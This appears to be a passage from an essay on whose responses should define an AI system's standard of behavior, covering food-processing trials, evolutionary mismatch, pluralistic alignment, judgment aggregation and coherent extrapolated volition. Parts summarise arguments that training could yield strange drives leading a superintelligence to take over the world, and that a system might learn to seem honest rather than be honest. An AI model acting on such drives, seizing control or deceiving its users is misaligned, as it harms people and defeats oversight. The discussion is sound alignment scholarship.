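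*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which people ate at home. The researchers delivered food to 55 overweight adults in England, 50 of them women, who had been getting about two thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food. The plan was for each person to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, both meeting British guidelines for healthy eating. People lost weight on both diets, 1.05% on the ultra-processed one and 2.06% on the other, so an ultra-processed diet evidently doesn't have to make people gain weight. The difference between the diets is also less certain than it looks, because it was much clearer in the first eight-week period than in the second. Of the twelve people who dropped out, ten did so while on the minimally processed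 diet.

### The dispute over the cause

Participants in the 2019 study rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. This counts against the simplest explanation of the result, that ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus, which people eat because it tastes better than anything in nature. Hall and colleagues considered three other explanations. Apart from drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more energy per gram. People also ate it faster, perhaps because it was softer. And it contained slightly less protein, so they may have eaten more of everything to get enough, although the researchers calculated that this could explain at most half of the difference in intake.

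Later work supports some of these explanations. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025), Forde, Heuven and colleagues gave 41 people in the Netherlands two ultra-processed diets that were equally well liked but differed in texture. People ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day when the texture made them eat slowly. In an interview with Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*, Hall described interim results from a second trial on the ward. When the ultra-processed food was rich in energy and mostly "hyperpalatable", people ate about 1,000 more kilocalories a day than on a minimally processed diet. When it was neither, they did not overeat, despite its many additives.

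"Hyperpalatable" here describes a food's ingredients, such as a combination of fat and sugar, rather than how people rate its taste. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* distinguishes these two measures of palatability and explains why it is hard to say whether ultra-processed foods are more palatable. A food could therefore count as a supernormal stimulus because of its ingredients even if the people who eat it rate its taste as ordinary.

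Some researchers doubt that there is a lasting effect. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, examined nine trials and concluded that they do not establish processing as a cause of obesity. They point out that participants' intake on the ultra-processed diet in Hall's trial fell slightly each day, and calculate that the gap in intake between the diets would have nearly closed in another two weeks. This is a bold forecast from so short a trial. Hall's averages imply a gap of about 557 kilocalories in the first week and 459 in the second, and at that pace closing it would have taken about another month.

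Rutigliani and colleagues make a stronger case about definitions. Researchers applied four classifications of processed food to the same 7,447 people in Spain. When they compared NOVA, the most widely used system, with each of the others, fewer than a third of people fell in the same fifth of consumption under both. "A meal of ultra-processed food" is thus a poor description of s in P(r | s, H, C). A description of the meal's texture and energy per gram predicts people's responses much better.

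### Explanations after the fact

Critics of evolutionary explanations object that anyone can tell a mismatch story once the behavior is known. The feeding trials show how easy this is. Participants did not find the ultra-processed meals tastier. If they had, the obvious comparison would have been Tinbergen's rod, but other mismatch stories are still available. People may have evolved to judge a meal by its bulk, which was a good cue to energy before factories removed the water and fiber. The feeling of fullness may have evolved to suit tough food that takes a lot of chewing, and so come too late when food is soft. Or an appetite for protein may once have kept people's diets in balance. All of these count as mismatch, so evidence for one does little to confirm the general idea, and when there is evidence against one, people just look for another.

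In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the meals from Hall's trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but took in about 330 fewer kilocalories a day, because they favored fruit and vegetables over more calorie-dense foods. Brunstrom and colleagues attribute this to a "nutritional intelligence" that balances energy against vitamins and minerals. If they are right, evolved drives still work well with the kinds of food they evolved around, as mismatch theory requires. But they proposed this explanation after the trial, and people might eat in much the same way simply because bulky food fills them up.

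An explanation deserves more credit if it leads someone to predict a result before seeing it. In a preregistered study, Forde and colleagues expected slower eating to reduce intake. Intake fell by nearly three times the 130 kilocalories a day they had assumed when choosing their sample size. They also expected a small weight loss, which did not occur, although body fat fell slightly. Their prediction came from earlier measurements of how fast people eat various foods and did not depend on any theory about ancestral diets.

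Human responses to new food are therefore partly predictable, at least by researchers who have studied similar food, and the direction of a response is easier to predict than its size. This weakens the claim that nobody could foresee how evolved drives respond to new conditions. It is less reassuring about situations unlike any that have been studied.

### From human evolution to alien AI drives

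Mismatch is also the basis of a well-known argument that AI systems will not share human drives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training an AI system to natural selection. Selection favored whatever spread human genes, yet it produced people who care about sweetness, sex and a great deal else, and who use contraception. Training favors whatever earns a high score, so it may likewise produce drives that nobody intended and that lead to very different behavior once conditions change. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), sets out the book's argument in four steps:

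1. Current methods will give AI systems a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behavior in training.
2. The world that such a system would most want is one that humans would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent system will be able to take over the world and turn it into what it wants.
4. Building superintelligence with current methods will therefore lead to a world that is worthless by human standards.

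The comparison with evolution supports the claim about strange drives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with such drives would not be satisfied with a modest share of the world, because at least one of its many preferences is likely to be open-ended, so the system could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy.

Carlsmith replies that training differs from natural selection, which could not have made genetic fitness itself a human goal because until recently no human had any concept of it. AI systems, by contrast, learn from vast amounts of human writing early in their training, and to predict it they have to understand what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". Later training can build on these concepts. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system may understand honesty without being motivated by it, but a concept present early is more likely to shape the system's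 eventual goals.

People now have the concept of genetic fitness, but hardly anyone has adopted it as a goal. This suggests that learning a concept late does not redirect existing drives, but it doesn't show what happens when the concept comes before the drives. Parental love may be a closer comparison. Ancestral parents could recognize their own children, and selection attached a strong drive to them. That drive has persisted in conditions no ancestor met, such as when children are conceived through in vitro fertilization. However, parents also love adopted children, so the drive seems to depend more on raising a child than on being genetically related to the child.

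One weakness of this reply is that a system may understand honesty well while its training rewards something that usually accompanies honesty, such as sounding honest to the people who grade its answers. Its drive may then attach to that cue, as the gull chick's did. Carlsmith's other evidence helps answer this objection, since fairly simple training has produced good behavior that carries over to at least somewhat unfamiliar inputs. He argues that anyone who learns from the bad surprises should learn from the good ones too. He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would seem strange if people really understood them, but he thinks this need not be catastrophic because a rough match may be enough.

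Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the human standard is no less definite, because strange drives in a machine change nothing about people. Their argument also doesn't make people a worse standard. They want to protect what people care about, and people care about it only because selection never made them pursue fitness alone.

### Human social drives as a starting point

A designer could try to build in some of the drives behind human responses, rather than copy the responses themselves, and leave out the harmful drives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, explores this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He considers a future AI system that learns as the human brain does. Its programmers would write a reward function, the code that determines which outcomes are rewarding to the system. Byrnes thinks innate drives play this role in people. He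 argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike machines probably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is hopeless anyway.

The two most important drives in this proposal are what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes people enjoy the thought that a friend is happy and dislike the thought that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes them enjoy the thought that a friend or someone they admire has a good opinion of them, and Byrnes traces pride, self-image and respect for social norms to it. The same brain circuits also produce spite toward enemies. A programmer could remove the spite by having the machine regard everyone as a friend, although Byrnes is not sure that empathy would work properly without it. He warns against copying human drives "slavishly", because they include bloodlust and status-seeking and have only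 ever operated in people, who have human bodies and grow up in a human culture at human speed.

This changes the reference group in P(r | s, H, C) to people who are incapable of spite, have no body and think a hundred times faster than other people, and no such person has ever existed. Byrnes uses human experience to guess how such a mind would behave, but that experience becomes weaker evidence as he improves on human drives.

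Both drives also respond to cues, and a powerful machine could produce those cues in extreme forms. Byrnes suggests that a machine driven only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because they would feel pleasure. A machine that craved admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. If a machine relied on cues such as faces and voices to decide who deserves sympathy, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

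Byrnes hopes that the two drives would restrain each other, as they seem to do in most people, who would not force anyone into a life of artificial bliss. He examines whether this balance would last through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest only because they might get caught, a risk that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not face. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, so his honesty must depend more on pride than on fear. Byrnes concludes that some such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that "it's not automatic". He has more hope for honesty that comes from a dislike of confusion than for honesty learned to please particular people, partly because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

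Radical change also creates a dilemma about learning. If a machine keeps adjusting its sense of good and bad to new feedback, new technology will eventually create cases where the feedback no longer matches what its designers meant. If it stops adjusting, its understanding of the world will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Fixing its values in advance would rule out moral growth and make it brittle, but without fixed values nobody can work out what it will want. Byrnes finds all of these options unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly favor continued learning and changeable values, since people already live that way. His preferred plan postpones part of the problem by having the machine study the situation and advise people instead of acting on its own, but he expects this to fail too. In a footnote, he guesses that if the plan worked at all, a machine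 built this way would not want to change its own motives, but he says he hasn't thought about it carefully.

As Byrnes points out, people would face these dilemmas even if nobody could build such a machine, because they also have to apply their values to new technology and new ideas. If experience changes the drives themselves, how people respond to a new world will depend partly on how they reach it. Studies of food give mixed evidence on whether experience does this. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes a trial in which 27 people aged 18 to 25 took about as much from a buffet after two weeks of ultra-processed food as after two weeks without it, although those under 22 seemed to take more. But participants in the trial by Dicken and colleagues reported weaker cravings for both sweet and savory food after eight weeks of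 minimally processed meals than at the start.

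## Whose responses could serve as the standard

Byrnes made up a reference group to suit his purpose, but most people who want humanlike machines have some ordinary human in mind and don't say which one. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" defines nothing, because "human" is not a definite comparison class. People differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks for comparing them, no agreed way to combine their abilities, and no fixed limit on time and other resources.

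Majumdar's remedy is to attach an explicit index to every claim of general intelligence, stating the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. This matters because a system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass a test made up of the first and fail a test made up of the second. Similarly, a system may match the hairdressers but not the rest of the town.

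P(r | s, H, C) already contains an index of this kind, so specifying H and C solves part of the problem. The shares are then definite wherever people's dispositions are definite. But a designer still has to decide which group to specify, and what a single machine should do when members of that group disagree.

### One case and three responses

Suppose a widower of 81 has stopped taking the pills that protect him from a stroke. His daughter remembers that he always did what his wife told him. She asks the family's AI assistant to phone him every evening in her late mother's voice and remind him. The assistant could refuse, it could ask him first and use the voice only if he agrees, or it could make the calls without telling him. Researchers describe the case to a thousand adults, who rank the three responses (the shares are invented):

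| Share of adults | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Refuse | Ask him | Call secretly |
| 35% | Ask him | Call secretly | Refuse |
| 25% | Call secretly | Refuse | Ask him |

The largest group dislikes any imitation of the dead. The next largest thinks the pills matter most. The smallest thinks asking him would spoil the effect and upset him for nothing.

### One named person

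The designer could tell the assistant to do whatever Ruth, a retired nurse, would do. Ruth would ask him first, so the assistant asks him. It can phone her when it is unsure what she would do. An assistant that copies her will treat similar cases about as consistently as she does, because her responses all come from one person.

The weakness of this standard is that it depends on who the person is. Many assistants adapt to their users, and the user here is the daughter, who wants the secret calls. If the assistant adopted her standard, her father would have to live by it. Ruth has no stake in the decision, but she has no special claim to make it either. She has never faced such a case, she may answer differently when she is tired, and she will not always be alive to consult.

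Predicting one person's answers is also hard. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models from three families on individual responses to the World Values Survey, an international poll. After seeing 1 to 21 of a person's other answers, the models picked the right answer 39 to 44% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but poll questions are much more ordinary than a call from a dead wife.

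### The whole response distribution

An assistant that copied the whole population would refuse in 40% of such cases, ask in 35% and call secretly in 25%. This is attractive because minority views survive and nobody has to decide who is right. A researcher simulating public opinion would want this.

An assistant that draws a new response each time would behave very oddly. Suppose two widowers in identical circumstances live next door to each other. Nearly every adult in the survey would presumably treat them alike, but the assistant would do so with a probability of only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 35%. If the daughter asked five times, the chance that the assistant would agree to the secret calls at least once is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, even if she offered no new argument.

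This happens because P(r | s, H, C) gives the share of each response for each situation separately and doesn't show which responses belong to the same person. A designer could instead pick one adult at random and use that adult's responses in every case. The assistant would then be consistent, but its standard would be a single person.

Sampling also reproduces bad responses as often as people would give them. If 2% of adults would frighten the old man into taking his pills, the assistant will do so in one home in fifty. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a system matched to a population will repeat that population's harmful answers at the same rate, and that randomness is undesirable where behavior needs tight control.

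A model can match a population's overall responses exactly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

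### The majority or the average

The most common first choice in the survey is to refuse. An assistant that always followed the most common choice would be consistent and would give everyone an equal vote. Where there is a correct answer, a majority can also be more likely to find it than any one of its members. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. When a case is new to everyone, nobody knows whether each person is more likely to be right or wrong, and people's answers are not independent if they all rely on the same misleading comparison.

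With three possible responses, there may be no majority view to follow. In the survey, 65% would rather refuse than ask him, 75% would rather ask him than call secretly, and 60% would rather call secretly than refuse. Whatever the assistant does, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when, as here, each person has a clear ranking.

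Counting only first choices avoids the cycle but makes the result depend on the list of options. If the researchers had left asking the widower off the list, the 35% who favor that response would have moved to their second choice, and calling secretly would have won 60% to 40%. In a novel situation, people may easily overlook an option.

Averaging people's responses doesn't give a better standard. The only midpoint between refusing and calling might be a call in a voice slightly like his wife's, which nobody chose. The averages in the V-shaped learning task likewise matched no learner's answer. Yet developers often aim at an average without saying so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this method rests on the implicit assumption that a model should fit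 the average preference, and that it treats the differences between people as noise.

### The best-informed people

A designer could also have the assistant do what experts would do. Experts are likely to know the risk of a stroke and how grieving people react to recordings of the dead, so their responses should be better than Ruth's, at least where the facts decide the matter.

But a specialist in old age might favor the calls while a bereavement counselor opposes them, and their training doesn't settle whether the widower's health matters more than his right to know who is calling. It is also hard to say who the experts are, because people usually judge experts by their record, and nobody has a record of judging calls like these. The designer could look for people with experience of something similar, but would first have to decide whether such a call is more like a placebo, a forged letter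 or an old answering-machine message, which is the question of how to generalize that the experts were supposed to answer.

Even a panel of experts may not have a joint view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of four medical experts who advise on vaccines for people over 65. Two think that vaccines A and B work. The third thinks that D works and A doesn't. The fourth thinks that A works and that, if B works, C does too. Each opinion is consistent, but together they contradict each other. If the panel keeps as many of these statements as it can without contradiction, it can end up either accepting or rejecting A. A majority vote would accept A, three to one, but a designer who considers the third expert far more reliable would reject it. The panel's advice therefore depends on how the experts are weighted, and in a new field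 there is little to base the weights on.

A designer might instead ask what ordinary people would say if they knew everything relevant, but that standard describes idealized people rather than any existing group.

### The discursive dilemma

Groups face a further difficulty when their judgments are logically connected. Suppose the law forbids AI assistants to manipulate people, and an act counts as manipulation if it both bypasses a person's deliberation and harms that person, and not otherwise. Three judges consider the secret calls:

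| | Bypasses deliberation? | Harms him? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 2 thinks that the voice influences the widower before he can think, but does him good. Judge 3 thinks that the widower will weigh the reminder as he always weighed his wife's advice, but will be heartbroken when he finds out. Every judge applies the law correctly. Yet a majority finds that the calls meet each condition, and a majority finds that they are not manipulation. Together, these findings contradict the law.

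An assistant trained on the court's majority verdicts would learn all three. If another family then asked for calls in the voice of a dead son, those verdicts would support two opposite responses. The assistant could refuse because of the court's findings about deliberation and harm, or agree because the court found that such calls are not manipulation.

The problem first attracted attention among legal scholars studying courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it is much more general and can be worse. In one of the paper's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts a different two of these conditions, so every condition has a majority, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.

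The judgments can be made at different times. List and Pettit also imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes bear on this decision, much as past cases bear on a new situation, and a third majority vote may conflict with them.

They proved that no better voting rule can remove the problem in general. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its denial. The assumptions about the rule that combines their judgments are:

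- universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are rational;
- anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which opinions;
- systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The group's verdicts must also be complete (it accepts each claim or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted). No rule meets all of these requirements.

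The case of the three judges shows why. "It bypasses deliberation", "it harms him" and "it is not manipulation" have two supporters each, so a rule that treats people alike and claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the definition. If the rule rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that the calls are manipulation, which implies the rejected claim that they bypass deliberation. Adding judges in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything, keeps the support for the three claims equal, so the argument works for any odd number of judges from three up. For an even number, a similar arrangement gives "it is manipulation" and its denial equal support, so the rule would have to accept both or neither.

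The argument extends beyond majority voting. In 2007 Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a stronger result, which doesn't require a rule to treat people alike. They required only that the group's verdict on each claim depend on opinions about that claim alone, and that the group accept whatever its members accept unanimously. For sets of claims like the court's, the only rules that meet both conditions and always give complete and consistent verdicts are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the same person's view.

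There are ways out, but each gives up one of the requirements:

- The group can name one person as its authority, which brings the designer back to Ruth.
- It can vote on the conditions and deduce the rest, in which case the court finds manipulation. But people disagree about which claims should come first. Someone may be surer that the calls are not manipulation than that they harm anyone.
- It can demand more than a simple majority. With three claims, a threshold above two thirds guarantees consistency. Every verdict in the table has exactly two thirds, so the court would have no view on anything.
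- Its members can come to differ in a more orderly way. If they can stand in a line so that, on every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, an odd-sized group's majority verdicts are consistent and match those of the person in the middle. Discussion may help to bring this about, but nobody can count on it when an issue is new.

Another proposal is to settle principles in advance. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) contrasts systems that continually add up people's views with a democratic approach, in which people agree on principles through voting and discussion. These principles gain legitimacy because people have actively endorsed them. But this resembles voting on the conditions first, and a majority may still reject what its principles imply in a case nobody foresaw.

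The theorem shows that a group may have no coherent generalization of its own, even if every member has one. Many groups' opinions do combine coherently. Even when they don't, the response distribution is still definite, since each of the three sets of opinions belongs to one third of the court. But a designer who wants to follow the group must then add a rule for combining opinions, and in some cases the choice of rule decides the answer.

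### Three forms of pluralism

Some researchers would rather preserve disagreement than reduce it to one answer. In a 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this, which later work on pluralism in AI has largely adopted.

A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. Such an assistant would explain to the daughter why people might refuse, ask or call. A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully adopt a specified perspective, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a particular population does, like the assistant that refuses 40% of the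 time.

With each of these, someone still has to choose H. For the Overton form, someone has to decide whose agreement makes an answer reasonable. For the steerable form, someone has to decide whose perspective the model may adopt and who may ask for it. For the distributional form, Sorensen and colleagues themselves ask who the target population should be for a general system such as ChatGPT. The Overton form also suits advice better than action, because the assistant can describe three responses, but the widower's phone must either ring in the evening or not.

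Researchers have since turned these definitions into tests and training methods. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models covered the views of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 is full coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer, which an earlier system did by combining several models. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief, so the user's opinion had in effect begun to replace the crowd's as the standard.

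Training models to follow instructions can make them harder to steer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after their developers gave them this training. The trained versions were worse at adapting to examples of a new pattern or a particular person's answers in 35 of 76 comparisons, and better in seven. A different training method mostly restored the ability and often brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the steerable form to organizations with different decision policies. In one field, some models followed an organization's way of deciding much more closely than others, but all were about equally accurate, so one could not tell from their answers alone whose values they were applying.

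Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and separated what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgments define success. Their comparison includes only the 29 works that specified both clearly enough and had human data for the reference group. None of these tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup. Researchers also disagree about how to classify adapting to a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate question, because predicting one user well doesn't show that a system represents anyone else.

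They also warn that giving every viewpoint equal weight is less neutral than it looks. If a designer splits "refuse" into "refuse because it is deceitful" and "refuse because it disturbs the dead", the total weight on refusing rises from one third to one half, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The reference group nobody chose

Developers who never choose a reference group still end up with something like one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the responses they preferred to everyday requests. The responses reflected different values, such as tradition, secularism, security and self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the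 side of secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

The models could express other values when prompted to. When the researchers drew four separate responses from a model, the set included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Developers usually train models on people's choices among responses that models have written. People can't choose a response they aren't shown, so this training tends to preserve the models' default values.

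Asking a model to answer as a generic human does not avoid the problem of choosing whose responses to use as the standard. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), researchers told models to answer a survey of values as a "typical person". The models' answers fell among those of Catholic European countries and varied much less than people's answers do.

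Naming a group helps only partly. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 answers that three leading models gave to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The models adjusted their advice when a country was named, but on average it was still more individualist than the survey answers, especially for Nigeria. For Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on an outdated stereotype. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. On average, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and prompts in local languages helped only a little.

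The source of the default is less clear. Many researchers blame training data that is mostly Western, but *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports the same Western lean in models from the United States, Europe and China, and a model adapted for Arabic speakers did not move toward Arab values. The paper attributes these results to the usual test, which it considers a poor instrument for language models. The test asks ten questions in English and converts the answers into a point on a two-dimensional map. This criticism is a good reason to distrust a model's exact position on the map, but it gives less reason to doubt the results of Zhang and colleagues, who judged the models by full answers to dozens of everyday requests.

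## Defining the target by what people would endorse on reflection

Whichever reference group (H) a designer chooses, some of its members will be misinformed, hurried or cruel when they answer. The designer might remove this problem by keeping the same H and changing C, so that the question is what those people would approve if they knew the facts and had time to think.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. P(box A | s, Fred, his present beliefs) is 1, while P(box A | s, Fred, told where the diamond is) is 0. Both numbers are facts about Fred, and nearly everyone would agree that a helper should go by what he would choose if he knew where the diamond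 was.

The designer also has to change what counts as a response. Someone who finds a wallet may know she ought to return it and still keep it, however long she has to think. So people should judge the possible responses instead of giving one, and r becomes a verdict such as "returning the wallet is acceptable". One person can accept several responses, or none, so the shares of people who accept each response no longer have to add up to 1.

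This standard excludes many faults that a copy of human behavior would include. Smith, who forgets to carry, would reject his answer of 28 once he checked it, and people who regret eating a packet of biscuits have already rejected their own response. But reflection is much harder to specify than a two-second limit. Fred needed only one fact about the boxes, but Yudkowsky then imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI system to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that he could write quite different programs depending on what happened to him during those years.

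### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of how people should reflect is reflective equilibrium. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman, who also invented "grue", introduced the method in 1955 to justify rules of logic, though he did not use that name. He held that a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with people's judgments about particular inferences. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

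A person starts with considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until her principles and judgments agree.

Suppose Nora wants to work out what counts as manipulation. She is sure that a salesman who plays on a widow's loneliness to sell her a cruise is manipulating her, and that a friend who cries while begging the widow to see a doctor is not. Nora first tries the principle that influence is manipulative if it works through emotion. By that principle the friend is manipulative too, so she adds the condition that the person influenced would be likely to object on learning how the influence worked. The new principle fits both cases, but it also implies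 that a charity is manipulative if it chooses its photographs by testing which ones make people feel guilty, since many donors would resent this. Nora had always thought such photographs harmless. She can make her principle and her judgments agree either by giving up that judgment or by changing the principle again to allow emotional appeals in a good cause.

Nora's choice between the stricter principle and the more lenient one affects how she judges cases she has not met. For example, an AI assistant might persuade a man to take his pills by telling him a sad story that it chose for its effect on him, and he would resent this if he knew. The stricter principle prohibits what the assistant did, while the more lenient one permits it.

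Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method, which only tidies up a person's initial judgments, from the wide version he preferred. In the wide version, the person considers every principle that might plausibly fit, together with all the arguments for it and whatever the sciences can contribute. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process, and he accepted that it might radically change a person's sense of justice. A researcher who recorded all of Nora's present judgments therefore could not tell from them alone which judgments she would end with.

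### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal applies a similar idea to everyone alive. A very powerful AI system would predict what people would want if they:

- knew more;
- thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had grown up further together.

The system would then act on the wishes that agree with one another. Yudkowsky calls the result humankind's coherent extrapolated volition. To illustrate the role of the wish to be a better person, he supposes that Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

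He allowed that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict, and that even one person's might be unclear. He used three rough measures of how far to trust them. *Spread* is how unpredictable a wish is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but might find some wishes of a far wiser Fred incomprehensible.

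When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the system weighs how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Blocking something takes less agreement than bringing it about, and this difference grows as the extrapolation moves further from people's present selves. Suppose our remote future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill their lives with them. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the system should leave the options open. If the predictions become too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. If human wishes in general turn out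 to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

The proposal gives an answer only where people's reflective wishes are predictable and agree reasonably well. Elsewhere it mostly recommends restraint, which is sensible for a system that could reshape the world but less useful to an assistant that has to either phone the widower tonight or not. Two days after first writing the rules, Yudkowsky decided that they might make a poor starting design too hard to replace, and might not belong in the starting design at all. He had come to see extrapolation mainly as a way of asking people what system they would want instead. Different starting designs might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and he was willing to accept any that made the world a good place to live.

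In the post *CEV*, a critic objects that people's ideals differ much more than their everyday wishes, so agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates. The critic would combine people's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result. The order of these steps can determine the answer, as with the rules for combining people's judgments. Combining first might well preserve more agreement, but it would also let today's prejudices influence the result before anyone had reflected on them.

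### Philosophy as a way of extending concepts

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), argues that AI systems will need to do this sort of reflection themselves. He starts from what philosophers do with concepts. Many of them long took knowledge to be justified true belief. Then they considered cases like a woman who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers had to decide whether to change the definition or the judgment, as Nora did with the charity.

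Carlsmith compares familiar uses of a concept to the data that train a network, and unfamiliar uses to inputs outside the training distribution. Philosophy is one way people extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Advanced AI systems will have to do this often, because they will help run a world very different from ours and make decisions that no human has faced. For example, a system that tries to be honest will have to work out what honesty requires of a speaker that knows far more than its listeners.

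There may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, and people with the same values may still disagree about how to apply them to pigs. Someone may care a great deal that others settle the question by the method she would use, even if she could not describe that method and only human psychology favors it. This is why Carlsmith writes of "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, instead of good or correct philosophy. If human-like philosophy depends on contingent facts about people, teaching it to a machine will be less like teaching physics and more like raising a child in a particular culture.

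A system would need two things:

- the capability to do philosophy of this kind well;
- the disposition to actually use it, when it could reason in some other way.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to gain the capability eventually without special effort, since a system better than people at everything is also better at predicting how they would extend their concepts. But it may come too late if people need it in the earlier systems that help with safety research. He worries more about disposition, because a system that can predict what humans would endorse may still not act on it.

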